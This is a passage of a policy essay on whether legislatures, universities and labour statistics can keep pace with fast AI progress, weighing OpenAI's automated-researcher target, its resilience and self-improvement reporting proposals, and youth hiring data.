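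A parliament that started in September 2026 could therefore have a narrow law in force before March 2028, but probably not a broad one. Even at California's faster pace, the length of task that AI can do would grow about tenfold between the bill's introduction and the day it took effect, if the recent trend continued. A duty to report whatever a developer's most capable system can do would stay relevant longer than rules that name particular abilities, which would become outdated in that time.

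Training people takes longer than passing a narrow law. A student who began a five-year doctorate in mathematics in September 2025 chose the subject when AI could do well in contests but wasn't settling famous open problems. About a year later, OpenAI released results on 372 of them. The student had four years left, and universities had hardly had time to decide what a thesis should be if a machine might prove its main theorem first. Some students will adapt well, perhaps by moving to questions that nobody has yet stated precisely. But starting a doctorate is hard to reverse, and nobody could have given this student useful advice in time.

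OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but its results will take longer to reach hospitals, schools and accounts departments, so it would be too pessimistic to treat that date as the deadline for all of this adaptation. Laws about what happens inside AI companies are more urgent than laws about jobs, because an automated researcher would first affect the company running it.

### What OpenAI proposes

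OpenAI has suggested ways to help society keep up, although they are less definite than its research targets. The broadest is what it calls a resilience ecosystem, which Altman and Pachocki describe as the organisations, systems and people that could help society anticipate AI-driven disruption, withstand it and recover quickly. OpenAI compares it with cybersecurity, which developed around the internet and has kept the risks tolerable without removing them. It wants national governments to use industrial policy to encourage something similar for AI.

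Altman and Pachocki also compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws. The comparison is apt, but societies were slow to make cars safer. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and American federal rules first required seat belts in new cars in 1968. A great many people died during that delay, but society could withstand it because cars improved slowly and a bad one could kill only a few people at once.

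OpenAI's proposal for compulsory public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement is better suited to an 18-month timeframe. A useful report would give the share of research projects that AI completed without help, how much faster the company's models were improving as a result, and how far its best internal model was ahead of its public one. Outside assessors would have to check the figures.

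In November 2025 OpenAI also asked developers and governments to keep measuring AI's effects. It said the effect on jobs had been hard to predict because AI's strengths and weaknesses are so unlike people's. Some of these measurements can be published quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson works, published payroll results for June 2026 in mid-August and plans to update them every month, whereas the Canadian survey took 11 months to appear.

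Faster measurement only helps if somebody acts on it. Legislators could save time by deciding now what should happen when a figure crosses a threshold. The United States already does this for unemployment insurance, which pays benefits for longer when a state's unemployment rate is high enough. A similar rule could fund training or first jobs if the hiring of young people fell by a set amount, even if economists disagreed about whether AI or remote work was to blame.

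OpenAI could also propose such thresholds for its own work. A report on recursive self-improvement that had no consequences would help the public see a fast transition more clearly, but it would not slow the transition down.

### Can institutions speed up?

Optimists can point out that institutions move faster when they have to. In March 2020 several governments took only weeks to design wage-support schemes for millions of people, because the emergency was obvious. ChatGPT appeared while European legislators were still working on the AI Act, and they added rules for general-purpose models. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another a year later. On this view, responses in 2025 and 2026 were slow because little had gone wrong, and institutions would do more after a larger shock.

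The labour data give a reason to doubt that political pressure will arrive in time. If AI continues to affect employment mainly through hiring, the change could become large before it causes much political trouble. When a thousand firms each hire one graduate fewer, nobody is dismissed and the graduates don't know each other, so the loss draws less political attention than a factory closure that puts a thousand people out of work on the same day.

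In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation before an emergency occurs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published the call under the title "We Must Act Now". Pessimists doubt that any institution could keep up with AI that improves itself, and OpenAI has partly conceded this by expressing doubts about ordinary regulation.

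The evidence so far can't settle the argument, because optimists and pessimists would both have expected roughly what happened. Until mid-2026 people decided how fast to adopt AI, total employment kept growing in the American sample, and the worst effects fell on a small group. This could mean that society is adjusting at a bearable pace, as optimists think, or that it hasn't yet had to adjust, as pessimists think. The data do count against the claims that AI had already caused mass unemployment and that a major law could pass as quickly as a new model comes out.

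The two views make different predictions for 2027. If institutions respond to pressure, new laws should pass faster as AI improves, and governments should react to the fall in youth hiring before the fall doubles. At California's pace, a law has to be introduced by about March 2027 to be in force by OpenAI's target date.
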